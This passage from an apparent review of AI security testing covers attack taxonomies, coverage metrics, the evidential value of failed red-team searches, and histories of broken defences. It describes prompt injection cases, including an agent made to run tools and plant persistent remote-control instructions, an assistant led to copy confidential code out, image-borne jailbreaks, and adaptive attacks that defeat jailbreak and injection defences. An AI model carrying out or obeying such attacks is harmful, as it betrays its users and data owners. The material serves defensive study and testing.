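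A defender who knew only that this was an evasion attack might try adversarial training, despite its costs. The eight steps suggest simpler measures. Stricter control of accounts might have stopped the team at step 2, tighter file permissions at step 3, and a closed interface at step 6. Any of these would have broken this particular chain, even with the model as easy to fool as before. (A determined attacker might then have found another route.)

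The steps also matter for interpreting a null result. Suppose an outside team had tested the same service for evasion by sending it queries, and found nothing. The team could have truthfully reported that it tested for evasion, but its result would have been little evidence about an attacker with a valid account, who could obtain a copy of the model and study it.

Attacks on agents can take many more steps. In one of the OpenClaw cases, the security company HiddenLayer used a prompt injection in a web page to make the agent run a tool without approval. The injection then planted lasting instructions that let an attacker keep sending the agent commands from a remote server. PromptRiskDB lists 18 steps and 17 techniques for this case. Five of the steps are resource development, in which the attacker prepares tools and infrastructure, and two are persistence. A label such as "integrity" would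 leave out the persistence. The victim most needs to know about the persistence because it means that closing the web page does not end the attack.

### From the matrix to a test plan

Consider again an assistant that reads and sends email for its user. To test it, a team can start with the threat model. Suppose the attacker wants confidential emails, can send messages to the user, and has no account at the user's company.

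The team then goes through the matrix and marks the cells that this attacker could use. Indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and exfiltration through the agent's tools are all relevant. Poisoning the model's training data is outside this threat model. The team should write down why it excluded each cell. The fact that a supplier trained the model is a good reason to leave the test to the supplier, but it isn't evidence that the supplier ran the test.

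Next, the team picks tests for each relevant cell. It might begin with techniques whose maturity ratings show that real attackers have used them. The team should test several variants of each technique, because an assistant that ignores one wording of an injection may obey another. Some of these variants should be adaptive. The team should also decide in advance how many attempts to make and what counts as a success.

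If a team tests a chain of steps in order and the assistant ignores every injection they try, they never find out what would happen after a successful one. Testers can get around this by starting partway along the chain. They give the assistant the attacker's instruction directly, as though an injection had worked, and see whether anything prevents the emails from leaving.

Finally, the team records what it did. A (made-up) record might look like this:

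| Cell | Variants | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through the text of an email | 12 | 240 | 0 |
| Injection through an attachment | 0 | 0 | Not tested |
| Memory poisoning | 3 | 60 | 2 |
| Exfiltration, assuming an injection has worked | 5 | 50 | 41 |
| Poisoned training data | – | – | Outside the threat model |

The team could truthfully report that none of its 240 injections by email succeeded. The full record is much less reassuring, because an attacker whose injection did work would face few further barriers to reaching the emails, and because nobody has tried attachments.

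*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) contains an example of such a record. It compares a set of attacks on agents, called ACE, with 25 threat categories from two lists by the security organisation OWASP. ACE represents 11 categories, partly covers three more, and does not cover the other 11. Several of those 11 concern parts of a system that the study could not observe, such as the training pipeline. A category counts as represented if ACE contains at least one attack of that type, and the paper states that this does not mean ACE covers every variant.

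### What a coverage figure measures

Coverage usually means the share of relevant cells in which the team ran at least one test. In the made-up record, it is three out of four, or 75%. Merging the two kinds of injection into one cell would raise coverage to 100% without any new tests.

Reported coverage also depends on how finely a taxonomy divides attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) describes an automated attacker that uses a taxonomy to choose its prompt injections, and it measures coverage by counting the techniques that succeeded at least once. Against one open-weight model, 31 of 34 techniques succeeded, or 91%. The same successes cover 78 of 132 sub-techniques, or 59%.

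The choice of list also affects which attacks a team tests. *AutoPI* takes its techniques from the PIAtlas catalogue, which sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. *SoK* (2026), the paper that presents PIAtlas, compares it with ATLAS and finds that construction appears in only three named ATLAS techniques and in a list of jailbreak strategies. Many of ATLAS's agent techniques concern how an attack reaches the agent, which PIAtlas leaves out. A team could therefore try every construction in PIAtlas through a single channel, such as email, and leave most of ATLAS's agent techniques untested.

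### The OWASP lists and Article 15

Many companies plan their tests from shorter lists. OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of common weaknesses in websites, publishes a list of the top 10 risks for applications built on language models. In December 2025 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) added a top 10 for agents, with input from more than 100 security researchers, practitioners and companies.

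The EU's AI Act has a still shorter list. Article 15 requires developers of systems that the Act treats as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to take measures, "where appropriate", against several named kinds of attack. The article was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

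The three lists correspond roughly as follows:

| Concern | OWASP, language models (2025) | OWASP, agents (2026) | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack | Adversarial examples or model evasion |
| Corrupted data or models | Data and model poisoning | Memory and context poisoning | Data poisoning; model poisoning |
| Components from others | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Pre-trained components, under model poisoning |
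| Leaks | Sensitive information disclosure; system prompt leakage | No separate entry | Confidentiality attacks |
| Too much power | Excessive agency | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse | None |
| Unsafe use of outputs | Improper output handling | Unexpected code execution | None |
| Misplaced trust | Misinformation | Human-agent trust exploitation | None |
| Other | Vector and embedding weaknesses; unbounded consumption | Insecure communication between agents; cascading failures; rogue agents | Model flaws |

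Someone who worked on spam filters in 2010 would have recognized the attacks listed in Article 15. The list doesn't name prompt injection, although "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" could be read to include it, and it has no category for an agent with more permissions than its job requires. The article sets no minimum number of tests and no maximum attack success rate, so a developer must look elsewhere to learn how much testing is enough.

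The OWASP lists mix attacks with weaknesses and accidents. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a design mistake, and misinformation may involve no attacker. This makes the lists untidy as taxonomies, but an accident can do as much damage as an attack. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to an online service in under an hour. A tester working only from a catalogue of attackers' techniques would have had no particular reason to check for runaway loops.

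### What Microsoft found in 100 products

By January 2025, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. It describes a finding in five parts: the system, the actor, the tactics and techniques (with reference to ATT&CK and ATLAS), the weakness, and the impact. The actor may be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The team recommends starting with what a system can do and where people will use it, then working back from possible harms to the attacks that might cause them.

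One of its main lessons was that breaking an AI system rarely takes sophisticated mathematics. Many attacks in the research literature compute gradients, but the team found that simpler methods often work as well or better, and that real attackers prefer them. In one test, a model that accepts text and images refused a harmful request in text but complied when the team put the instructions in an image.

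In another test, the weakness was outside the model. A video-processing product used an outdated piece of ordinary software, and an attacker could have reached the company's internal resources by uploading a specially made video. Testers who tried only jailbreaks could have missed this. The remedy was the ordinary one of updating the software and isolating it from the rest of the system.

Microsoft claims in its review that attackers often do best with simple methods aimed at the whole system. The claim deserves some weight because it rests on the experience of people who had done a great deal of testing. But Microsoft published lessons and examples rather than a tally, so readers can't tell whether simple attacks on the surrounding system matter more than attacks on the model in nearer 30% or 80% of cases.

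More recent testing suggests that attacks exploit the two kinds of weakness together. Help Net Security reports that the security company Mandiant found prompt injection remains a primary way into companies' AI systems, alongside badly set file permissions and weak access controls. In one assessment, Mandiant's testers prompted an internal assistant to copy confidential code to an outside account they controlled. The assistant had permission to read the code, and the outside site was on the company's approved list. A model better at resisting such prompts might have refused, but narrower permissions would have stopped the attack even if the model had followed the testers' instructions.

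### Does coverage reward checking boxes?

A list of known attacks includes only attacks that somebody has already thought of. If customers or regulators ask for high coverage, a developer can run one easy test in each cell and report 100%. The developer can also train the model on the listed attacks, which may improve test results more than security. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, thought red teaming could be valuable, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater".

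Tests that cover every technique in ATLAS can become incomplete within months as the list grows. A team that tested all 66 techniques listed in September 2025 would have covered at most about two-thirds of the 101 listed eight months later.

The number of techniques an attacker uses can also be a misleading measure of how dangerous they are. The AI company Anthropic mapped a state-sponsored espionage operation onto ATT&CK and found 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Many attackers it rated as medium-risk used a similar number. The operation stood out because the attackers had an AI system do much of the work with little human help, which ATT&CK did not yet list as a technique.

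The best reply to this objection is that a list at least shows which of its entries went untested. If a team works without a list and never thinks of attachments, its report won't mention them, and readers may not notice. With a list, someone can ask about the empty row. The consultancy Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) goes further and argues that teams without a shared vocabulary are the ones who overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

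Some evidence suggests that attackers without a list rely on the same few techniques. *AutoPI* examined the successes of two other automated attackers. One attacker's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes, and the other had five techniques that each appeared in at least 76%. A low success rate from either would mostly be evidence about a handful of techniques. Aiming for variety can lower the success rate, though. On three shared sets of tasks, *AutoPI*'s strategy for maximising coverage succeeded in 73.6% of scenarios, while its strategy for maximising success reached 86.9%.

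This reply works only if the testers publish the empty rows along with the score, and it does nothing for attacks missing from the list. It also doesn't settle how to divide a limited number of attempts. Suppose a system has exactly one weakness, in one of 30 cells, and each attempt in the right cell has a 1% chance of exposing it. A team with 300 attempts could make ten in every cell, which gives a detection probability of

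1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or just under 10%, wherever the weakness is. If the team spends all 300 on a single cell, its chance of finding a weakness there is about 95%, but its coverage is only one cell in 30. Concentrating is the better choice whenever the team thinks that this cell has more than about a 10% chance of containing the weakness. With no idea where to look, the team should spread its attempts. But a team with a good reason to suspect one technique may have to accept a terrible coverage score to give itself the best chance of finding the attack.

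## Whether a failed search can count as evidence

Some security researchers doubt that a team learns much about an email assistant by trying 240 times to inject instructions into it and failing every time. Others treat the result as ordinary evidence, whose strength depends on how good the search was.

### Why nobody can observe security

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from an asymmetry in predictions. If someone predicts that an event will happen but gives no date, the event can prove them right, but nothing can prove them wrong. Take the prediction that an attacker will guess a certain six-character password. A break-in would confirm it. Years without one would not refute it, because the break-in might come tomorrow. (Herley had used a six-character password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident.)

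Let Y be the set of all passwords that will keep an account safe from now on. A break-in can show us that a password isn't in Y, but we can never confirm that one is, because we would have to know the future. Herley calls such a set untestable. The same reasoning applies if Y is a set of spam filters or chatbots.

No observation can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security, even if the claim is false. For example, someone who says that a secure password must contain a digit is claiming that every member of Y contains one. To refute this, we would have to produce a member of Y with no digit, but we can't identify any member of Y.

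A single successful attack can refute the claim that a security measure is sufficient. For example, guessing one random password of more than 40 characters would refute the claim that all such passwords are secure. A new attack can show that existing measures aren't enough, but no event can show that one of them was unnecessary.

Herley blames this for the way security advice piles up. Having a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a break-in at one account from spreading to the others. If we mistake it for a necessity, a person with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords has to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of π. (The passwords account for 4,000 of the bits, and remembering which one goes with which account takes the other 525.)

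We could test the weaker claim that a measure improves security by comparing people who use it with people who don't. But even if both groups fare equally well, the measure may still help. It may protect against an attack that hasn't happened yet, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. Attackers may also have found an easier way in for now. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a fair comparison would need millions of users and several years.

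Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For example, a chatbot's developer could commit to dropping a filter if the same set of jailbreaks succeeds equally often with and without it. The claim that the filter helps against these jailbreaks could turn out to be false, which makes it worth testing, but it doesn't cover other jailbreaks.

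The argument also depends on the claim having no time limit. "Nobody will get past this filter during next month's contest" can turn out true or false by the end of the month. But a company deploying the filter wants to know about later years too, and about attackers who ignore the contest's rules.

### What a proof leaves open

The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk has argued that "there is no (and cannot be) empirical evidence for the security of a design", and that researchers must therefore reason within a formal model. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, reply that formal reasoning can't show that attacks on a real system are infeasible either. A proof starts from axioms and reaches conclusions about a mathematical object, and only observation can help determine whether a real computer behaves like that object.

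Their examples include SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Researchers had proved a variant of it secure, but others then attacked it. The proof was correct, but its model left out differences in how real implementations respond to errors, and the attackers used those differences to extract small pieces of secret text.

Proofs also rest on assumptions about what attackers can and can't do. Herley points out that if we wrongly assume attackers can't do something, a successful attack will eventually expose the mistake, but if we wrongly assume they can, we build a defence against it and never find out that it was unnecessary.

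*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) lists nine reasons why a guarantee can fail. They fall into three groups: we may not know exactly what we want a system to do, our reasoning about it may leave something out, and people may misplace their trust or have the wrong incentives.

One example from the first group is an Android phone tool for cropping pictures. It marked the unwanted part as cropped but left the data in the file, because nobody had thought to require that cropping delete it. Anyone who cropped a photo of a credit card before sharing it may have shared the whole card.

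A proof can be very demanding and still leave something out. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, and researchers proved in 2013 that it keeps information confidential. Spectre, an attack that reveals secrets through tiny differences in how long a processor takes to run a program, appeared four years later. The proof made no false assumptions about seL4's code, but it did not cover timing.

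A system may look secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it. Böhme suggests bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, as a kind of economic guarantee. If a company offers a large reward and nobody claims it, that is some evidence that a flaw is hard to find at that price. The evidence is weaker if few skilled people knew about the reward or if a criminal buyer would pay more.

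Böhme compares security tools to fishing nets and argues that some fish will slip through every net, but he still thinks nets are useful. He wants researchers to keep looking for flaws that a method missed, then repair both the system and the method. He also regards seL4 as among the most secure systems ever built, despite Spectre, which suggests he thinks evidence can sometimes favour security.

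### How a null result can support security

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how a failed search can help. Let P be the probability, before the search, that the system is secure under the stated threat model. Let d be the detection probability. If the system is secure, the search is certain to find nothing. If it is insecure, the search finds nothing with probability 1 − d. After a null result, the probability that the system is secure is therefore

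P / (P + (1 − P)(1 − d))

The table gives this probability for three priors and three searches.

| Prior P | d = 0 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A failed search for attacks is no evidence that none exist if it had no chance of finding one. A fishing net with large holes will bring up no small fish whether or not the lake is full of them. If the search had some chance of finding an attack, its failure raises the probability that none exist at least a little, provided we weren't already certain.

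It is hard to reject this conclusion while accepting that a successful attack counts against security. Take P = 0.5 and d = 0.3. The search then has a 15% chance of finding an attack, which would reduce the probability of security to zero, and an 85% chance of finding nothing. If a null result left the probability at 0.5, we would expect the search to lower our confidence on average, so we should have lowered it already. The expected probability after the search equals 0.5 only if a null result raises the probability to about 0.59, since 0.85 × 0.59 ≈ 0.5.

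The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a null result is if the system is secure than if it isn't. That ratio is 1/(1 − d), or about 1.4 for the weaker search in the table and 20 for the stronger one. An essay on the website Read the Sequences applies the same reasoning to gaps in the fossil record. Few animals leave fossils, so the lack of an intermediate fossil is very weak evidence that no intermediate animal existed.

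In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that scientists who study the distant past use missing evidence even where they had no strong expectation of finding any. He thinks they are right to, because doing so gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. Null results do have this use, since a red team that finds nothing has a reason to check its tools and its judge. But this isn't much of an objection to the formula, which allows a failed search to be weak evidence even if it would probably have failed anyway.

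Several weak searches can together provide stronger evidence than one. If ten teams search independently, each with d = 0.3, an insecure system has only a 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8% chance of surviving them all. Starting from P = 0.5, ten null results raise the probability of security to about 0.97. But if all ten teams run the same list of attacks and get the same results, the last nine searches add no evidence and the probability stays at 0.59.

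The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Herley denies that an observation can establish security, and the formula is consistent with this. Unless we were certain before the search, the probability reaches 1 only when d = 1, meaning the search could not have missed an attack. Herley also accepts that evidence can corroborate the claim that a measure is sufficient. Krawczyk's statement does conflict with the formula, because he starts from the true premise that no measurement can prove attacks infeasible and concludes that there can be no evidence at all.

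How to choose values for P and d remains in dispute. Herley complains that people who defend security measures end up judging subjectively which assumptions are plausible, and a made-up value of d would be another such judgement. The prior, P, is a little easier to estimate, because one can look at how similar systems have fared. The record of published defences that were later broken is a good reason to start with a low value.

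For a large language model, P may be close to zero. If we think there is only a 0.1% chance that a chatbot has no jailbreak, an excellent search (d = 0.95) that finds nothing raises that chance to about 2%, so we would still be nearly sure that a jailbreak exists. It is more useful to ask how rare successful attacks are.

### Putting a limit on the success rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

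p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no successes would have been below 5%. (This isn't quite the same as a 95% chance that the rate is below 3%, which would also depend on a prior.)

For the team with 240 failed injections, the limit is 1.25%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 72% chance of getting through at least once. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the team would need about three million failed attempts.

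The limit also depends on how many real successes the team's judge recognises. If the judge recognises only half of them, the rule's 1.25% limit applies only to recognised successes, and the real rate could be as high as 2.5%.

A bigger problem is that the attempts may not be independent. The team made 240 attempts by trying each of 12 variants of the attack 20 times. If every try of the same variant has the same outcome, the team really has only 12 trials, and the limit rises to 22%. Most real cases will fall between this extreme and full independence, and readers can't tell where if a report gives only the total number of attempts.

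### Estimating what a search has yet to find

The rule of three uses no information about the attempts except that they failed. A method that uses more information comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on German naval codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. For each message, an operator picked a group of three letters from a book as part of the key. Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a group that the codebreakers had never seen.

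Their estimate is

f₁ / n

where n is the number of messages so far and f₁ is the number of groups seen exactly once. To see why it works, take one message away at random. With probability f₁/n, its group occurs in none of the others, so it would have been new to someone who had read only those. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tries this on a simplified simulation. After 2,000 messages, 802 groups had occurred once, which gives an estimate of 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a group that hadn't appeared in the first 2,000.

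*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs another program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. Each input takes some path through the tested program's code, and these paths correspond to the letter groups. An input that causes a new kind of crash counts as taking a new path, so the chance that the next input reveals a new flaw, which Böhme calls the residual risk, can't exceed the chance that it takes a new path.

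In one experiment he ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. It found no crashes.

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a much smaller upper limit on the crash rate after 24 hours, about 0.024 in a million. The Good–Turing estimate has the advantage of showing how much new program behaviour the fuzzer is still finding, and so whether it is worth continuing. After 12 hours, the expected wait for a new path was a minute and a half, but after 24 hours it was 15 minutes.

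The estimate can go badly wrong when one input reveals many new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives a made-up example in which the tester counts pieces of code instead of whole paths. The hundredth input enters a long, unexplored branch, and the number of pieces seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain something seen only once. There are three, so the estimate becomes 0.03. In tests on eight real programs, this method cut the typical error to a fifth.

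To apply the method to a chatbot, testers would have to decide what counts as a new behaviour. If they sort 240 answers only into refusals and non-refusals, and all are refusals, no kind of answer has occurred exactly once and the estimate is zero. Finer categories might reveal several kinds of half-refusal that had each occurred once, which would suggest that the testers had more to discover, but the estimate would depend heavily on the categories they chose.

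### When the attacker chooses the inputs

Both methods assume that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. This is reasonable for accidental failures. If a company tests a chatbot on a random sample of its customers' questions and finds no failures, it can use the rule of three to put an upper bound on next week's failure rate, as long as the questions don't change much. The assumption may also hold for attackers who copy jailbreaks from the same public collection that the testers used.

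An attacker who chooses inputs deliberately may use one that a tester would almost never have tried. If the attacker is at most k times as likely as the tester to use any particular input, the attacker's success rate is at most k times the tester's. After 10,000 independent failed attempts, the upper limit on the tester's success rate is 0.03%. The limit on the attacker's rate is then 30% if k is 1,000, and there is no useful limit if k is 10,000. For an attacker who has worked out which input to send, k may be in the billions.

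A tester may be unable to produce some inputs at all. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate, and *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) adds that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions, had been fuzzed for years before someone reading its code found a one-line error that could have let an attacker shut the program down.

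A search that adapts as it runs also breaks the assumption. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and build later inputs from them, so the chance of finding a particular flaw can rise during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this effect adaptive bias. In the libjpeg-turbo experiment, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. The statistical forecast for fifteen minutes was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

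Longer forecasts from the same experiment were also inaccurate. After 24 hours, a related estimate was that the fuzzer had found about 98% of all the paths it could ever find, which implies a total of roughly 5,200. By the end of the week it had found 5,392. Böhme found that the estimates generally improved as the fuzzer ran longer, and this error is small for someone deciding when to switch off a fuzzer. It would matter more to someone who treated the remaining 2% as a limit on what a determined attacker could discover.

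Human red teams also learn from failed attempts. A tester whose first 200 jailbreak attempts fail may notice that one kind of wording produces longer refusals, and use that to design the next 40. Those 40 may be much more likely to succeed than the first 200. Treating all 240 as equal trials could then understate both how hard the team searched and what an attacker could do by starting from where the team stopped.

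### Measuring the detection probability with planted flaws

The most direct way to estimate d is to plant known flaws and count how many the testers find. For example, a developer could train several copies of a chatbot so that each is vulnerable to a different kind of jailbreak, and give them to a red team along with the original. The team should not know which copies have planted flaws, or it might search those harder.

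Say the team finds 7 of 10 planted flaws and nothing wrong with the original. The estimate of d is then 0.7, and a prior of 0.5 rises to 0.77. But ten flaws are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% interval for d runs from about 0.35 to 0.93, so the final probability could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.93. Even if the team had found all ten, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that d is at least 0.74.

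Planted flaws can also reveal that a test is broken. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents built programs that check mathematical proofs, along with tools meant to stop the agents from cheating. When Philipp planted defects to test these safeguards, the proof checkers stopped every attack, but the other tools let defects through in six places. He fixed these and measured again. Earlier, a deliberately altered checker had passed its own verification even though it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof.

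The method's main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. People tend to plant the kinds of flaw they already know about, which are also the kinds testers tend to look for. Training a flaw into a chatbot may also change its behaviour in other ways that make the flaw easier to detect. If planted flaws are easier to find, the measured d will be too high, and the null result will look more reassuring than it should.

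One partial remedy is to measure d separately for each class of attack. Nelson and colleagues built a check for SpamBayes that caught dictionary emails but not targeted poisoning, so a single average would have been misleading. Even separate figures leave out any class of flaw that nobody knew to plant.

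## Published defences that later fell, 2017 to 2026

One way to judge a search for attacks is to have other people repeat it. Researchers who publish a defence usually include tests in which most attacks failed, and sometimes another team then attacks the same defence. Four studies published between 2017 and 2025 did this for a total of 44 defences. The first three concern evasion of image classifiers, and the fourth jailbreaks and prompt injection.

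### Ten detectors of altered images

Making a classifier label altered images correctly had proved very hard, so some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them and evaded all ten.

They began with a strong standard attack that was not designed to avoid detection. Six of the ten detectors did much worse against it than their authors had believed. For example, one caught 99% of the images that simpler attacks produced. Against the stronger attack it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

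Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that fooled the classifier and the detector together. Five detectors added no protection against these attacks, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

The original tests of the detectors mostly used weak attacks, and several used only small pictures of handwritten digits. One detector relied on a statistical difference between altered and original digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the pictures, where the pixels of real digits are almost always zero and a typical attack changes them slightly. The difference disappeared on colour photographs.

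Their own first attempts sometimes failed too. One detector runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and rejects an image if the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the images from the first attack they designed for it. They found that the quantity the attack optimised suited the search badly, and with a better choice the attack succeeded 98% of the time. They considered this the only detector they had not completely broken, because the attacker had to change colour photographs about five times as much, though the changes were still invisible to people.

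### How a defence can hide a weakness without removing it

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for the scrambled gradients that make standard attacks on image classifiers fail.

Take a toy classifier that looks only at the brightness b of an image, on a scale from 0 to 100, and computes the score

s = 56 − b

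The model gives the right answer as long as its score, s, is positive. The original image has a brightness of 52 and a score of 4, and the attacker may change the brightness by up to 10. The slope of the score is −1, so each extra unit of brightness lowers it by one. The attacker follows the slope and raises the brightness to 57, where the score is −1 and the model gives the wrong answer.

Now suppose the developer adds a defence that rounds the brightness down to a multiple of 5 before computing the score.

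| Brightness | 47 | 52 | 53 | 57 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After rounding | 45 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Score | 11 | 6 | 6 | 1 | −4 |

Brightnesses of 52 and 53 now get the same score, so the slope at 52 is zero. An attack that follows the slope never changes the brightness, and a tester who ran only that attack would find no way to fool the classifier. But a brightness of 60 is within the attacker's limit and still fools it.

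The attacker can recover the signal by comparing points that are further apart. Between 47 and 57 the score falls from 11 to 1, an average slope of −1, the same as before the defence. The attacker can also ignore the rounding when calculating the slope.

Rounding produces what Athalye and colleagues call a shattered gradient. Defences can also hide the gradient by changing each input at random. A gradient computed once is then misleading, so the attacker has to average over many random draws. A third kind of defence passes the input through a long chain of repeated computations, which can make the gradient too small or too large to use.

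### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the papers accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Nine proposed or tested a defence that was said to resist white-box attackers but had no mathematical proof. Seven of these defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

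Most of the original tests had failed because they depended on gradients that the defence had spoiled. One defence randomly resized each image and added a border before classifying it. Its authors considered an attack that would average over many of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Under their strongest attack, the classifier was still right on 32.8% of the images it classified correctly without an attack. Athalye and colleagues carried out the averaging attack and reduced this to zero.

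Another paper contained evidence against its own defence, which replaced each pixel's value with a string of ones and zeros. The paper reported 80% accuracy under white-box attack when the defence was combined with adversarial training, but only 67% on images made to fool a different model. The white-box attack should have reduced accuracy at least as much. Athalye and colleagues got accuracy down to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

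The two methods that held up were both forms of adversarial training. Under attack, one classified 47% of images correctly and the other 15%. Both had been published with modest claims and with results showing that attacks often worked.

Some of the other authors disputed what their work had claimed. One team said it had never intended its detection method as a defence. Another thought its defence might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how the defence rebuilt the images.

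### Signs that the attack is at fault

Carlini and colleagues published guidelines in 2019 that list common mistakes in testing defences. Several of the checks they recommend can reveal a failing attack even if the tester does not know where the defence is weak.

| Result of the test | Why it suggests a failing attack |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an attack of many steps | Many steps should achieve at least as much as one |
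| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has all the same options and more |
| Random changes fool the model where the attack found nothing | A directed search should do better than chance |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate | All the smaller changes are still allowed |
| The attack fails even with no limit on changes | The attacker could swap in a picture of something else |
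| Doubling the number of steps finds more successes | The first search stopped too early |
| The attack fails on a similar model without the defence | The attack may not work on anything |

The third check would have exposed the toy defence. Three of the 21 whole-number brightnesses from 42 to 62 fool the classifier, so a few dozen random tries would almost certainly find one.

Some published accuracy figures can be ruled out by reasoning alone. If an attacker may change every pixel by half its full range, any image can become plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. A higher measured accuracy means the attack failed to find some changes that would have fooled the classifier.

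Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their checklist as a test to pass, and its first item is an instruction not to follow it mindlessly. A defence could satisfy every item and still be useless, and some of the strongest known defences don't satisfy them all.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Almost none of the defences published by 2017 had been tested by their authors against an adaptive attack, but about a third of those published in 2018 had, and nearly all had by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen of the newer defences from three leading conferences and still got past all of them, at least in part.

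Breaking these defences required no new techniques. The researchers who proposed them had often reused an adaptive attack that broke some earlier defence, without considering how to change it. Others had built attacks so complicated that the parts interfered with each other, or had stopped their attacks after too few steps.

One defence was designed to destroy the gradient. The paper that proposed it reported 50% accuracy for a version with adversarial training, tested against attacks of only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0.16% by averaging the slope over 20,000 random points around each image, much like comparing distant brightnesses in the toy example.

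In another case, Tramèr and colleagues noticed that two versions of an attack had succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time in the published results, although the two normally differ by only a few percentage points. They read the code and found that it left out a standard step. After restoring the step and using a simpler search, they reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero without the defence detecting anything.

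A third defence was random enough to misclassify unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could defeat it by submitting the same image repeatedly.

One defence proved weaker than reported even though its authors, according to Tramèr and colleagues, "seemed to have done everything right". It used a separate detector for each class of image. An attacker only has to fool the detector for the class that the classifier picks, but the attack in the original evaluation used some of its permitted changes on other detectors. A corrected attack lowered the accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another. Tramèr and colleagues had expected the defence to survive, and they doubted that anyone could lower the accuracy much further.

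They sent their findings to the teams behind all thirteen defences. Twelve replied and confirmed that the attacks worked. One team added that it had left out the standard step on purpose.

They advised treating existing attacks, including adaptive attacks on other defences, only as a sanity check, because for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

### Twelve defences for language models

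Researchers who moved to language models largely went back to static tests, often with jailbreaks or prompt injections that had worked on earlier models. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) found that most work on defending agents still used static tests.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defences of four kinds. Some add text to the prompt to keep the model on its task, some train the model on known attacks, some use a second model as a filter, and the rest rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

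The automated attacks all repeat the same cycle. The attacker proposes inputs, scores the results, keeps the most promising inputs and revises them. In one version, a language model rewrites earlier attempts based on the target's responses, with up to 800 queries for each scenario. Another version also trains the attacking model during the attack.

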